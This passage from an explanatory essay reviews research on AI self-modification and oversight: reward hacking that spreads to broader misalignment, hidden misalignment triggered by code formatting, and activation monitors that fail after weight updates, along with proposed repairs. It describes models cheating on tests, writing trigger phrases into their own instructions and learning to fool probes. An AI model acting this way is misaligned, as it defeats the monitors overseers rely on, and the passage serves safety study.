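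The documents apparently changed what the model said about reward hacking but not what it associated with reward hacking. A second set of documents linked reward hacking to judging acts by their consequences, a link the model did not already have. After learning to cheat, the model trained on this second set gave more answers that judged acts this way. Jose and Stastny conclude that adding an association is easier than overriding one, at least in the one model they tested and with this amount of text. Their result fits the view that existing categories shape what a model learns, and it suggests that a model's stated opinions are a poor guide to those categories.

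Whichever explanation is right, the original finding suggests that an AI that trained itself to pass more coding tests could accidentally change how it behaves outside coding, even if it wanted to keep its goals. The theorem that a realistic agent avoids harmful edits assumes that the agent can foresee such side effects.

### Behaviour that ordinary tests miss

Correcting a system afterwards or diluting the harmful examples may leave misalignment that standard questions don't reveal. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. When the prompt also told the model to format its answer as Python code, 25.0 per cent were misaligned.

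Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code worked better, but 0.41 per cent of answers were still misaligned when the coding format was present. Finding such a rare fault takes many tests. If a fraction p of answers is bad and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing at least one in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When 0.41 per cent of answers are bad, a tester who knew the right format would need about 730 answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad answer. A tester who did not know the format might never see one.

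### Why evidence about one version may not cover the next

A developer might argue that a chatbot is safe because it refused 10,000 dangerous requests, a monitor catches the requests it fails to refuse, and it has no access to outside accounts. New weights could undermine the first two reasons, and new code around the model could undermine the third. The argument may have been sound for the version the developer tested but be weak evidence that the next version is safe. It also would not show that the next version could still learn from correction, an ability Wang and colleagues want every edit to preserve.

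Monitors that read activations are especially vulnerable to changes in a model, because they depend on where the network represents something. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models to detect harmful requests, private information, high-stakes situations and requests the model should refuse. He then updated the models without changing the probes. He scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

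Rounding the weights to save memory lowered a probe's score by at least 0.05 in only 1.9 per cent of cases. Further training lowered it that much in 43 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the method, and about 14 per cent of the probes fell below 0.70, which Duan counted as unusable. Probes for private information failed most often and those for refusal least often.

New probes trained on the updated models typically recovered 98 per cent of the lost performance. The models could still distinguish private information from other text, but the direction that encoded the distinction had changed. The changes in weights broke many of the monitors, though there was little sign of conceptual change.

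A monitor can also fail while its ranking score stays the same. Suppose it raises an alarm for any score above 5, harmless messages score from 0 to 4, and harmful ones score from 6 to 10. If an update adds 2 to every score, the ranking is still perfect, but some harmless messages now set off the alarm. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports this failure in updates to public models. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts that triggered an alarm rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent, although the ranking scores in their main tests changed by at most 0.0058. With a million harmless messages a day, that increase would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

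Some readings do remain valid when training changes. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained probes to identify which of five hidden concepts a model had learned to conceal, and found that the probes often worked on models trained under a different procedure. Those models had learned closely related tasks, so their representations were less likely to diverge. Duan's refusal probes also continued to work well, even when the extra training concerned refusal. How long a reading stays valid therefore depends on what it measures and how the model is updated.

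### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is to try the most easily reversed changes first. For example, a system could edit its notes or tools before its weights. Ren and colleagues recount that in the 1990s, Schmidhuber and colleagues built reversal into the system itself with a "success-story algorithm", which undid self-modifications that were not followed by a lasting increase in the rate of reward. However, such a rule would keep a change that raised the reward by cheating.

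Starting with reversible changes means giving up some of the more durable gains that come from training. Restoring an old file also does not undo actions the AI has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a database. A change to a prompt is not always minor, because a model with a hidden fault like those Dubiński and colleagues found could write the triggering phrase into its own instructions.

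Deeper changes could require permission from people or from a separate system. Wang and colleagues suggest having the AI submit its edits from an isolated environment, with the approval process outside its control and perhaps protected by hardware. But if a system proposed 100 edits a day and each took half an hour to review, the work would require more than six full-time reviewers. Under that pressure, they might start relying on the system's own summaries, which can be misleading, as GPT-4o's account of version 50 was. When an edit changes the system's weights, reviewers also cannot easily read the edit itself.

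Developers can compare how an AI behaves before and after a change. Stroganov's blind test is a simple example. It gives both versions the same questions and ignores verdicts that depend on the order of the answers. A safety comparison would need an independent judge, many samples per question, and questions in varied formats. The developer would also have to keep the old version running. Comparing each version only with the previous one could miss a slow drift, so developers would also need to compare it with a much earlier version that they had examined thoroughly.

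Duan recommends rechecking monitors after every change to the weights. Rechecking all of them each time takes a lot of time, but he found that a program could predict which ones were most likely to fail. When there was time to recheck only 30 per cent of the monitors, using the program to choose them revealed up to 38 percentage points more of the serious failures than simpler selection methods did.

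Many of the failures are also cheap to repair. If h is the old model's list of activations for a text and h′ is the new model's, a developer can use ordinary texts to find a matrix A for which

Ah′ ≈ h

The old probe then reads Ah′ instead of h′. This repair needed no newly labelled examples and worked in all 111 damaged cases in Duan's test, where success meant recovering half the loss or bringing the score above 0.70. The alarm threshold has to be reset separately. When Shire and Kim fitted A by one common method, the false alarm rate was far from its target in all 27 cases. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts corrected the rate in the nine cases they report for this repair. Checking how many harmful prompts the monitor now misses still requires labelled harmful examples.

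The repair would be less suitable after a real conceptual change. It translates the new activations into the old ones, which have no equivalent for a distinction the old model never made. The hospital AI's probe for "alive" might work perfectly on every patient from before ventilators and still fail to show that the system now recognised a third state.

Wang and colleagues would also test whether a system can still learn from correction. Testers would give a copy of the system a fixed set of corrections, then check whether it applied them to new cases. Developers could reserve part of the network for future corrections and keep ordinary training from using it. Wang and colleagues accept that the reserve would lower performance and compare it to leaving braking distance between cars. They do not say how large it should be. A competitor that did without one might have the better product in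 the meantime.

### When a change makes a system safer or easier to read

Self-modification could also improve safety. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models trained on the same problems with the loopholes closed did not learn to cheat or become more misaligned. An AI that found and repaired faulty tests in its own training would remove one source of bad values. It would have to give up easy rewards, and people would need to check that it had closed every loophole.

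People can also use readings of a model's internal activations to guide how they change it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models to produce activations that score low on probes for harmfulness and dishonesty. This reduced harmful answers to harmful requests more than several other methods did at a similar level of usefulness, and it took fewer examples. But a model may learn to score low on the probes while behaving as before. One version of the method therefore keeps updating the probes as the model changes, and another trains new ones from scratch after each update.

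A system might redesign itself to be easier to read. The Breakout network that Astra wrote was already easy to read, but making larger networks readable involves harder trade-offs. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe a design change that gave more neurons a single clear meaning but made others harder to interpret. They also note that letting each neuron have several meanings helps a network represent more concepts at a given size, so a fully readable network might be larger and more expensive to train.

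Developers could keep an AI readable by rejecting any edit that stopped an existing monitor from working. By Duan's figures, a strict version of this rule would reject a large share of ordinary training updates, including many that only moved a representation. A more practical rule would allow the system to make a change if it also supplied a working repair for each monitor the change broke. People would then have to test those repairs on examples the system had not seen, because an AI that wrote its own monitors could write ones that never raised an alarm.
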